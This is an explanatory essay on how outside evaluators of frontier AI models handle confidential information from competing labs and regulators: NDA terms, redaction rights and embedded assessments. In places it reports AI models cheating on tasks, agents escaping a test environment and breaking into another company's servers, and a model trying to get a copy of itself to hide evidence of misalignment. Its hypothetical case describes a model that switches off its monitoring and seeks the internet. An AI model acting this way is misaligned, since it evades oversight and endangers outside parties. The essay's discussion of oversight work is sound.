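# Confidentiality conflicts when one AI evaluator serves competing labs and their regulators

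## Who tests frontier models, and what they learn in confidence

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that develop them (labs) test the models themselves and also let outside organisations (evaluators) test them, often before public release. An evaluator may be a nonprofit, a company or part of a government. It tries to find out what a model can do, whether its safeguards work and whether the lab is careful enough.

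A few evaluators work with several competing labs, and some also advise or belong to the governments that regulate those labs. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covers much of what they learn. This contract limits what the recipient may reveal and usually how it may use the information. An evaluator can therefore learn something from one lab that a competitor would pay for, a regulator would want to know, or the public would want to be warned about.

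Few people in the field want labs to avoid the problem by publishing everything. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They would rather have independent auditors see the private material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on, much as financial auditors do. This works only if the auditors can publish useful conclusions without revealing confidential information.

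### The evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has the widest reach. This nonprofit studies AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own) and assesses whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. By its own account, METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also partners with the UK's AI Security Institute, which helps fund it, and has a paid contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office, which supervises large AI models under EU law. It takes no money from AI companies but uses a significant amount of free model access from them.

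For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had simultaneous access to the most capable internal models of four competing labs: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This included the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Each lab also gave METR information about how it used and monitored AI inside the company. METR wrote a private report for each lab, the labs approved which non-public information could be shared more widely, and METR then wrote a single public report.

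Apollo Research specialises in testing for scheming, in which a model pursues goals of its own while hiding them. Its best-documented tie is to OpenAI. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which drew on pre-release checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of its staff to spend four months inside OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes six weeks on site from early December 2026, with access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, as one of the lab's evaluators, along with METR and the consulting firm Accenture.

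Two evaluators are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce and also began as an AI Safety Institute. OpenAI listed both among its outside testers, along with METR, Apollo and a company called Pattern Labs, in its response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

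Labs usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, as Brundage and colleagues note, so any public list of these ties may leave some out. A dash in the table means the announcements name no government.

| Evaluator | Type | Labs | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon | UK institute (partner and funder); European AI Office (paid contract); US standards agency's AI consortium; California cybersecurity task force |
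| Apollo Research | Private research organisation | OpenAI | US Senate (testimony) |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | OpenAI | – |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Anthropic | – |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | Several, including OpenAI | Part of the UK government; joint testing with the US institute |
| CAISI | Government | OpenAI (as of 2025) | Part of the US government; joint testing with the UK institute |

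These organisations' access has changed a good deal since 2023. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests on early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4, but until recently evaluators often got only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since a misaligned model can do damage inside the company long before release, and that many risks depend as much on the lab's procedures as on the model. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both moved towards embedded assessment, in which outside staff work inside the lab with access to internal systems, documents and employees. Evaluators who once saw mainly a model's answers may now see how the lab made the model, which is much more valuable information.

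### Why the same few evaluators serve everyone

There are too few evaluators for each to serve only one lab, partly because the skill is scarce. Testing a frontier model properly takes people who can tell when a test result is misleading, and many of them have worked at a lab or are close to someone who has. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) gives two examples. An Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. A lead outside investigator of an AI agent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. According to METR, he joined after the investigation ended. Some White House officials and AI executives regard the existing groups as too close to the labs. People in the field reply that it has always been small, and that former lab staff are well suited to the job.

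The need for security further limits who can do this work. An evaluator that holds several labs' secrets is an attractive target, and it has to defend itself on a nonprofit's budget. METR (2026) described two incidents in a security update. In March, attackers stole a key for public models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

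According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. That may well enlarge the pool of evaluators, but demand is growing too. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks every frontier lab to embed several evaluation organisations with expertise in different risks. If five labs each embedded three evaluators, and no evaluator could serve two labs, they would need fifteen separate organisations with deep technical expertise. In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI both turned to METR within about a month of each other.

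Even if there were enough evaluators for each to work with only one lab, each would have fewer models to compare and would be in a weak position to publish bad news. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) describes independent evaluation as already relying on the goodwill of a small group of companies, and an evaluator with a single client would rely on just one. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models instead. That would remove the shared evaluator but give the labs' secrets directly to their competitors.

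### Five kinds of confidential information

"Confidential information" covers things that differ a great deal in who wants them and who gets hurt if they come out.

Trade secrets are the most familiar kind. They include training methods, unpublished research results, and how much computing power (compute) a lab has and how it divides it. Rivals that learn these secrets can skip the experiments behind them, and the lab that ran those experiments loses its lead. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers may see this as commercial self-interest, or as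 a safety measure if they think the AI race is already too fast. Outside readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

Other facts are sensitive mainly because of their timing. Knowing what an unreleased model can do and when it will come out would help a rival plan its own launch or an investor place a bet, but most of that value disappears on release day. In an account of how it protects confidential information, METR (2026) puts the capabilities of unreleased models, the timing of tests and the identity of the lab at its most restricted level. Its staff should avoid remarks that could indirectly reveal such facts, such as "no lab currently has anything close to" some ability, because a listener may reasonably assume that the speaker has seen what the labs have not released. The policy also warns staff about forecasting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge.

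Evaluators also learn about weaknesses in a model's safeguards. To find out what a model could help a malicious user do, an evaluator has to get past its refusals. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks labs for a "helpful only" version of the model, one without the training that makes it decline harmful requests, and for the ability to switch safeguards off. A successful test may leave the evaluator with a working method for getting dangerous help from a model. Criminals would gain most from that method, but other labs could use it legitimately to check whether it works on their own models. Publishing it harms the public as well as the lab, though usually much less once the lab has a fix.

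A hazard is a dangerous capability, flaw or incident that could harm people outside the lab. Some safeguard weaknesses are also hazards, but secrecy affects the two differently. A trick for getting round a refusal does little damage while nobody knows it. An agent that gets into other companies' computers does damage even if nobody knows about the problem, and the people it could harm cannot prepare unless someone tells them. Kalkar and colleagues cite a series of agent breaches in 2026 that included hacking into government data and leaking users' information. Disclosure helps potential victims, regulators and any lab whose models share the flaw, but the lab that built the model faces embarrassment, delay and possibly lawsuits.

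The last kind is know-how, which belongs to the evaluator. With each engagement, its staff write better tests and learn more about where models tend to fail. This benefits the next lab they test, and METR eventually publishes much of its own methodology. But some know-how has to stay secret for a while, especially from the labs, because a lab that knows the test questions can train its model on them, deliberately or not, and the score then means little. This is roughly why the UK AI Security Institute wants guarantees that labs will not log its tests. It is hard to separate an evaluator's know-how from a client's secrets. For example, "check the monitoring software early" sounds like ordinary professional experience, but if the evaluator learned it by watching one lab's monitoring fail, that lab may consider it confidential.

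### Three conflicts

A conflict of interest, in this setting, is a tie or a second duty that could distort an evaluator's judgment or its use of information. Such ties can be financial or personal, but the conflicts discussed here would remain without them because the evaluator has different obligations to different parties.

The first conflict is between a lab and its rival. Any information an evaluator carries from one to the other, whether in a report or in casual conversation, can shift the competition between them. This can happen without dishonesty, because a researcher who has seen a clever technique at one company still knows it when evaluating the next company's models.

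The second conflict is between a lab and a regulator. A lab may give an evaluator access to its systems to get an expert opinion, not to be inspected. But METR has a contract with the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI, and it studies the same risk inside the labs. Its president testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026), weeks before its team started work inside Anthropic. Several US states have begun to give private evaluators official standing as independent verification organisations (IVOs), which will make it more common for evaluators to work for both labs and regulators. Information can also pass from regulator to lab, since a lab would want to know what a regulator is planning.

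The third conflict is between confidentiality and public safety. The labs may all prefer to keep findings private, and the people at risk are not parties to the contract. For example, Transluce's agreement with OpenAI bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

### The case of Lab A and Lab B

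A hypothetical case involves all three conflicts. An evaluator is testing an unreleased model at Lab A. During long tasks, the model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it and then looks for a way to reach the open internet. One style of request triggers this behaviour nearly every time. Lab A's engineers trace it to a training method they have never published, and they mention that the release is six weeks away. The evaluator found the behaviour with a test that one of its staff had devised on the job.

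Next month the same evaluator is due at Lab B, which it suspects of using a similar method. Meanwhile, a government asks the evaluator for advice on draft monitoring rules that will bind both labs. As drafted, the rules would miss this flaw.

This case involves all five kinds of information. The flaw is a hazard, the request that triggers it is a weakness in the safeguards, the training method is a trade secret, the release date is market-sensitive, and the evaluator would claim the test as its own know-how. The evaluator must decide whether it may run that test on Lab B's model, whether it may tell the government about a gap in the draft that it knows of only because of Lab A, and whom it may warn if Lab A decides to release on schedule. Turning down the other two jobs would not solve the problem, because a sudden refusal is itself a hint, and Lab B's model would go without the test most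 likely to find the same flaw.

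## What confidentiality agreements let evaluators say

The evaluator's options regarding Lab A and Lab B depend first on its contract with Lab A. Most such contracts are secret, and some forbid disclosure of their own terms, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers of unreleased models. The excerpts probably come from more than one agreement, because some passages call the evaluator "Supplier" and another calls it "Receiving Party". Individual evaluators may have negotiated different terms.

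### What the contract covers

OpenAI defines confidential information broadly, to include the terms of the agreement itself and anything the evaluator learns about the company's business, technology or research while doing the work. The definition also covers the evaluator's own work product, in particular anything it makes or discovers by using an unreleased model. A test score for such a model is therefore confidential even if the evaluator wrote the test, ran it and marked the answers. Information is exempt if it is already public, if the evaluator can show that it had the information beforehand, or if it came from someone else who had the right to share it.

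OpenAI treats a model as non-public only if it is still unreleased on the evaluator's proposed publication date, so an evaluator can publish some results by waiting for the release. But one passage lifts confidentiality only for results from the version available to the public, and evaluators often test other versions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer safeguards. If METR's contract contains that passage, results from the railfree version stay confidential after launch, although they may be the best evidence of what the model could do if misused.

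The contract also limits how the evaluator may use information that it never reveals. OpenAI's evaluators may use confidential information only to perform services for OpenAI. If the evaluator advises the government on its draft monitoring rules and steers the rules towards the flaw it saw at Lab A, it has used Lab A's information, even if it never mentions the lab.

A research exception lets an evaluator use its own work product for non-commercial research, publication and teaching if the use reveals nothing confidential and OpenAI approves any publication or disclosure in writing. The exception probably suits METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations, better than a firm that would charge the next lab for the same test.

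The duty of confidence lasts two years from the date of disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. Several generations of models come out in two years, so most ordinary information is out of date by the time the evaluator can share it, but the evaluator might never be able to share a trade secret such as Lab A's training method.

Many NDAs also require the recipient to return or destroy confidential material when the work ends. OpenAI's excerpts contain no such clause. Deletion would protect a lab if hackers later broke into the evaluator's systems. But an evaluator that has deleted its transcripts cannot recheck a disputed result or find out whether next year's model has the same flaw.

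A law or court order can override the contract. OpenAI's evaluators may disclose what the law requires, provided they try to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment for it and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. This exception helps a regulator with the power to demand information, but it does little for an evaluator that wants to volunteer a warning, unless a law requires the evaluator to report the hazard.

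The excerpts contain no whistleblowing clause, but US law gives whistleblowers some protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields individuals from liability under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. It would not protect an employee who went to the press, or one who believed that a model was dangerous but not that anyone had broken the law.

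### What staff remember

Some technology companies put a residuals clause in their NDAs, which lets the recipient of confidential information reuse whatever its staff remember without consulting documents. These clauses usually exclude anything staff memorised on purpose and grant no rights to patents or copyrights.

A residuals clause matters a great deal when an evaluator's next client is a rival of the last, as is often the case for METR. It would let a researcher who saw a clever monitoring technique at one lab suggest it to another the following month. Good safety practices would spread faster, but training methods would too. A lab that agreed to the clause would therefore have a strong reason to keep its best methods from the evaluator.

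OpenAI's excerpts contain no residuals clause, and their limit on what information may be used for makes no exception for memory. On a strict reading, a researcher breaches the agreement if something she learned at OpenAI guides where she looks at the next lab. She cannot unlearn it, and OpenAI could rarely prove that a question came from her memory of its systems. A narrower limit that let staff use what they remember about testing, but not about training, would probably serve both sides better.

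The test that exposed Lab A's flaw is a harder case than something the evaluator remembers. The evaluator devised it while working for Lab A, so under terms like OpenAI's the test would be confidential. Running it on Lab B's model might count as non-commercial research. But Lab B could see the test in its logs, which would be a disclosure, and the evaluator needs Lab A's written approval for that. By asking for approval, the evaluator would reveal to Lab A that it suspects another lab of having the same problem.

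OpenAI's terms exempt information that an evaluator develops independently, but only if the people who develop it had no access to OpenAI's information. Unlike a large consultancy, a small nonprofit may run out of such people, especially if it shares material internally, which tends to improve the work. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team handled the confidential material at first, and METR later shared information about the report with the rest of its core staff. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the exemption would no longer have covered information developed by anyone who received confidential details that way.

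### METR's reports on OpenAI's models

METR's freedom to publish has grown since its first evaluations. In March 2023 it was still a team inside the Alignment Research Center, and it tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a 2024 METR post, says these tests were informal pilots or research collaborations and should not be called audits. METR worked under NDA, with no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further to see what it might become capable of), and it never had access to the version that OpenAI released.

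By August 2025 METR could publish a long report on GPT-5, although OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. OpenAI also gave METR much better access than before, and answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about whether anything in the model's training or design might make METR's results misleading. According to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the extra access had made the evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones and that OpenAI deserved credit for sharing sensitive information.

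Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions in an online comment. METR had removed further details and specific wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI on August 1. He wrote that the redactions did not affect the report's conclusions or tone. That is easy to believe of the longer extracts, but the checklist matters more because OpenAI's answers were part of METR's evidence. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that those answers raised its confidence in the results. A carefully worded assurance can cover less than it seems to, and readers cannot check this without the exact wording.

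METR's November 2025 report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, includes a table that sets each of METR's key assumptions beside a summary of what OpenAI had told it. For example, OpenAI said that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR warned that it had not verified these statements. One assumption concerned METR's forecast that for the next six months, OpenAI's models would still fail at least half the time on software tasks that take a skilled human more than 20 hours. Beside this assumption, METR wrote only that OpenAI had shared confidential information about it, so readers learn that METR saw something reassuring but not what it was.

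The June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol was also subject to approval by OpenAI's communications and legal team, yet it included findings that the team might have preferred to leave out. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating also made METR's main measurement unreliable. This measurement estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to succeed at it half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR also reported that the incidents OpenAI had shared with it included some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

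### METR's reviews of Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic and METR tried a different arrangement in 2025. Anthropic wrote a case that its models posed little risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read both the full text and the redacted version meant for the public, and Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. Anthropic released the case together with METR's review in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

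METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the result balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of the redacted material was relevant to METR's own disagreements with the report. The redactions covered details of how Anthropic trains models and filters training data, how its models differ from one another, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR found them justified on balance, but thought readers needed to know more about how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between two of its models. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in effective compute, a measure of computing power that accounts for better algorithms. Readers still do not have the estimate, but they know that it exists and which claim depends on it.

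METR's confidential questions also led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Anthropic had first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discussed five redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that disclosing the redacted passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. But it thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm, and that a redaction labelled as protecting public safety also protected Anthropic's operational security. METR could raise these minor objections only because it had read the redacted text.

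However, METR assessed only the redactions that Anthropic had marked, not whether Anthropic should have published the other information it shared in private correspondence. This gap was wider in the third review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The section had no redactions, but it relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, and METR did not judge whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

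### Why labs want to approve publications

OpenAI says it reviews what evaluators write to protect confidential information and make sure the facts are right. It describes NDAs as what allows it to share non-public information at all. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier labs, makes a similar case for limiting what evaluators receive. It argues that labs need to protect intellectual property such as training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that detailed descriptions of safeguards could help people get round them. The Forum therefore recommends giving evaluators only the minimum information necessary, under confidentiality agreements and strict rules for handling data.

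These are good reasons for a lab to check a draft for secrets, but much weaker reasons for letting it stop the whole publication, since it could simply remove the secrets. Checking facts is useful too, but it gives a lab more room to argue. A lab might say that a model described as cheating had found a legitimate shortcut, and withhold approval until the evaluator agreed. According to METR, OpenAI would check for confidential material and would not be approving conclusions about safety or risk, but this was an informal understanding rather than a contractual limit. OpenAI's description of the review also includes checking factual accuracy.

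### Whether approval biases the public record

The obvious objection is that a lab with a right of approval can block bad news and let good news through. METR's disclosures about its own texts provide some evidence:

| Subject of METR's text | Lab's power over the text | Changes that METR reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Approval | Three kinds of detail redacted |
| Anthropic's pilot report (October 2025) | Publication review | None |
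| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Approval | None to conclusions or tone |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report (March 2026) | Redaction and veto | One minor criticism reworded |
| Anthropic on automated R&D (May 2026) | Redaction and veto | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Approval | None to conclusions or tone |

The May 2026 review is the best evidence against the objection. Anthropic had argued in a report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom, it said, believed that the model met its threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Five had at first given answers that pointed the other way, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR learned from confidential private correspondence that one of the five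 never directly answered the question, and it published this even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review.

Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, because evidence outside the report suggested that the risk was very low. METR's reports on the three OpenAI models and its other two reviews for Anthropic were also broadly reassuring about catastrophic risk. So labs have approved sharp criticism of their reasoning and their models' behaviour, but none of these cases shows whether a lab would approve a finding that its new model was too dangerous to release.

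Outsiders might also never learn that a report was blocked, particularly if the agreement itself is confidential. Throughout the two 2026 reviews, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would notice if no report appeared.

Bias can also enter before anyone reviews a draft, because an evaluator that wants to keep a developer's cooperation may soften its wording without being asked. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports and marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three had no company involvement and all concern Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, so every listed report on an American model had the developer's cooperation. There is no sign that METR has softened its wording, but a list of redactions would not reveal it if it had.

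METR acknowledged in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It defends the arrangement as a way to develop evaluation methods without the friction of formal oversight. It also argues that labs should be able to share technical details in confidence and check that a report does not leak them. These arguments are persuasive for a pilot, but less so once the public or a government starts to rely on the results.

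A lab can give an evaluator deep access without having a veto over what it publishes. The four labs that opened their internal models to METR for the *Frontier Risk Report* could redact their own non-public information, but METR did not need their approval to publish. As a courtesy, METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. The labs kept some leverage because any of them could have withdrawn partway through. They also removed some interesting supporting details, and METR noted redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR wants its reviews for Anthropic to move toward similar terms, with a right to redact but no general veto.

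If Lab A could only redact the report, it could remove the training method and the request that triggers the flaw, but the evaluator could still disclose that the model sometimes switches off its monitoring. If Lab A had a right of approval, it could delay the whole report until after the launch or block it permanently.

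## Evaluators who work inside a lab

A lab decides what to send a remote evaluator, but it has less control over what an embedded one sees. A researcher working in the lab's office may overhear a conversation about the next model, or open a document to check one fact and find an unpublished training method. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, expect on-site evaluators to come across more sensitive information than remote ones, sometimes by accident, and think this may put a lab's intellectual property at greater risk.

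A lab's files may be safer when evaluators work on site than they would be on an evaluator's servers, because the lab can put physical controls around its most sensitive systems and limit what visitors take away. But the evaluator's staff may still remember what they saw after they leave.

Labs worry about embedding evaluators who also work for their rivals. METR has a team inside Anthropic and has also agreed to assess OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), the labs feared that embedded staff could take proprietary information to competitors. The negotiators discussed having lab employees watch the embedded teams, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

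Employees are unlikely to speak candidly to an evaluator while a colleague watches. A ban on working for competing labs at the same time would be manageable if it applied to individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The first two engagements

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, at Anthropic. One staff member spent three weeks red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) part of the software Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the exercise uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Because there was only one visitor and the target was narrow, Anthropic could keep track of what METR had seen. But METR had learned where Anthropic's monitoring tends to fail, and four months later it was working inside OpenAI.

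That second engagement began after OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days on site in July and August studying how the agents had behaved. Even on site, they had a more limited view of the incident than an employee would, since they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

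According to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI had already made the incident public, which probably helped because the company had less left to hide. An embedded team that discovers an incident unknown outside the lab may face a much harder negotiation.

### OpenAI's protocol

In September 2026, both labs' leaders promised much more than these pilots had offered. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access", and his company endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters reported that both labs privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

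On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models, and its commercial position differs from that of the other three. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols on scope, the on-site environment, disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Apollo and Transluce have each described what they negotiated, which clarifies how these rules work.

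OpenAI sets each assessor's access according to what the evaluation needs. Its announcement, quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), mentions checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR can set its own priorities, but its first phase is limited to a single training run. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception, and can read raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. It can ask for more access during the review, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and it will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

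Narrowing an assessment's scope is the simplest way to protect secrets, because the assessors see fewer of them. But it also makes the assessors less likely to find a problem that nobody had thought to look for, and finding such problems is one of the main reasons to have them work inside the lab.

Working on-site protects the lab's files better than the evaluator's own know-how. OpenAI supplies Transluce's staff with devices, infrastructure and temporary workspace, so confidential material can stay on machines that OpenAI controls. But Transluce may use some of its own tools and tests on the models, and if it runs them on OpenAI's equipment, OpenAI could in principle see how they work. An evaluator that wants to reuse a test therefore has some reason not to bring it on-site.

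If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact at the company. It can then escalate to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or take a concern directly to the committee if the normal route fails. This direct access prevents an executive from hiding a finding from the board. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, so an evaluator that disagreed with it would have to look outside the company, perhaps to a government.

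### Conversations with employees

Confidentiality agreements are hard to apply to conversations, because people don't label which of their remarks are confidential. OpenAI handles this through attestation, in which the company formally confirms something an evaluator has heard. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

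OpenAI also keeps a list of employees approved to talk to Apollo. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before talking substantively. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally.

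A good argument for attestation is that a formal request makes the company check what its engineers say, since an engineer may be mistaken or may describe how a system worked six months ago. Such checking proved useful in METR's first review for Anthropic. Anthropic had told METR that training put negligible pressure on its model's chain of thought, and it discovered the possible error only when METR pressed for details. A formal statement also makes the company responsible for what it confirms.

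The arrangement works much less well when an employee knows something that OpenAI would rather not confirm. A worried engineer who is not on the list cannot have a substantive conversation with Apollo in private, because Apollo has to involve OpenAI first. Someone on the list has more freedom, but if Apollo requests an attestation, OpenAI learns what Apollo has heard and can guess who talked if only a few people knew it. Apollo's right to report a refusal helps readers only if Apollo can also say roughly what OpenAI refused to confirm.

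The evaluator saw Lab A's model switch off its monitoring, so the evaluator could establish this without any attestation. But it knows only from Lab A's engineers that an unpublished training method caused the behaviour. Under terms like Apollo's, it would need Lab A to confirm the cause, or would have to reproduce the effect itself, which would be difficult without access to the method.

### Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods

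OpenAI's protocol calls for assessors to disclose conflicts of interest. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems or conflicts of interest. The lab and the public are likely to worry about different conflicts. OpenAI has most to fear from an assessor whose partner works at Anthropic, while a reader of the evaluator's report should be more concerned about one whose partner works at OpenAI. A lab's screening will tend to catch the first kind of conflict, so the evaluator has to look out for the second and ideally tell readers about it.

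The protocol also provides for cooling-off periods, which usually bar a person from certain work for some time after an assignment, so that what they remember is less useful by the time they work with a competitor. Charnock and colleagues list these periods, along with vetting and supervision, as ways to reduce the risk to intellectual property.

The length of the waiting period, which is meant to protect one lab's secrets from another, matters a great deal for a small evaluator. Suppose an assessor who spends four months at OpenAI must wait six months before working inside a rival. If the evaluator alternated its staff between labs, each assessor would be embedded for only four months in every ten. Sending the same people back to OpenAI would avoid the wait, but they would have less to compare OpenAI with and would probably grow closer to the people they were assessing, which could make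 them less independent.

### Redaction, delay and the right to explain

The embedded pilots have better terms than the contracts that OpenAI excerpted in 2025, which included a right of approval. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control over its report, though OpenAI can read it in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

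The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models severely limits an embedded assessment. If Transluce found that a released model behaved well and an internal one did not, its public report would cover only the released model.

OpenAI's protocol also includes responsible disclosure periods. The company's September principles for outside assessors similarly included time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense when publishing a weakness would help someone exploit it, but less sense for a finding that outsiders can hardly exploit, such as a lab's careless checking of its monitoring alerts. If such a delay ran past the release of a new model, the public would learn of the problem too late to influence the decision to release it.

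Anthropic went further on access, announcing on October 15 that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team has six members, that their access to internal tools and systems is almost the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic also provides hardware and a place to work. It still keeps some information private because malicious users could exploit it or because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

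| | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks | Six people |
| Access | Limited by agreed scope | Not comparable to an employee's | Employee-like |
| What the lab may redact or withhold | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Any non-public information |
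| What the evaluator may say about this | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |

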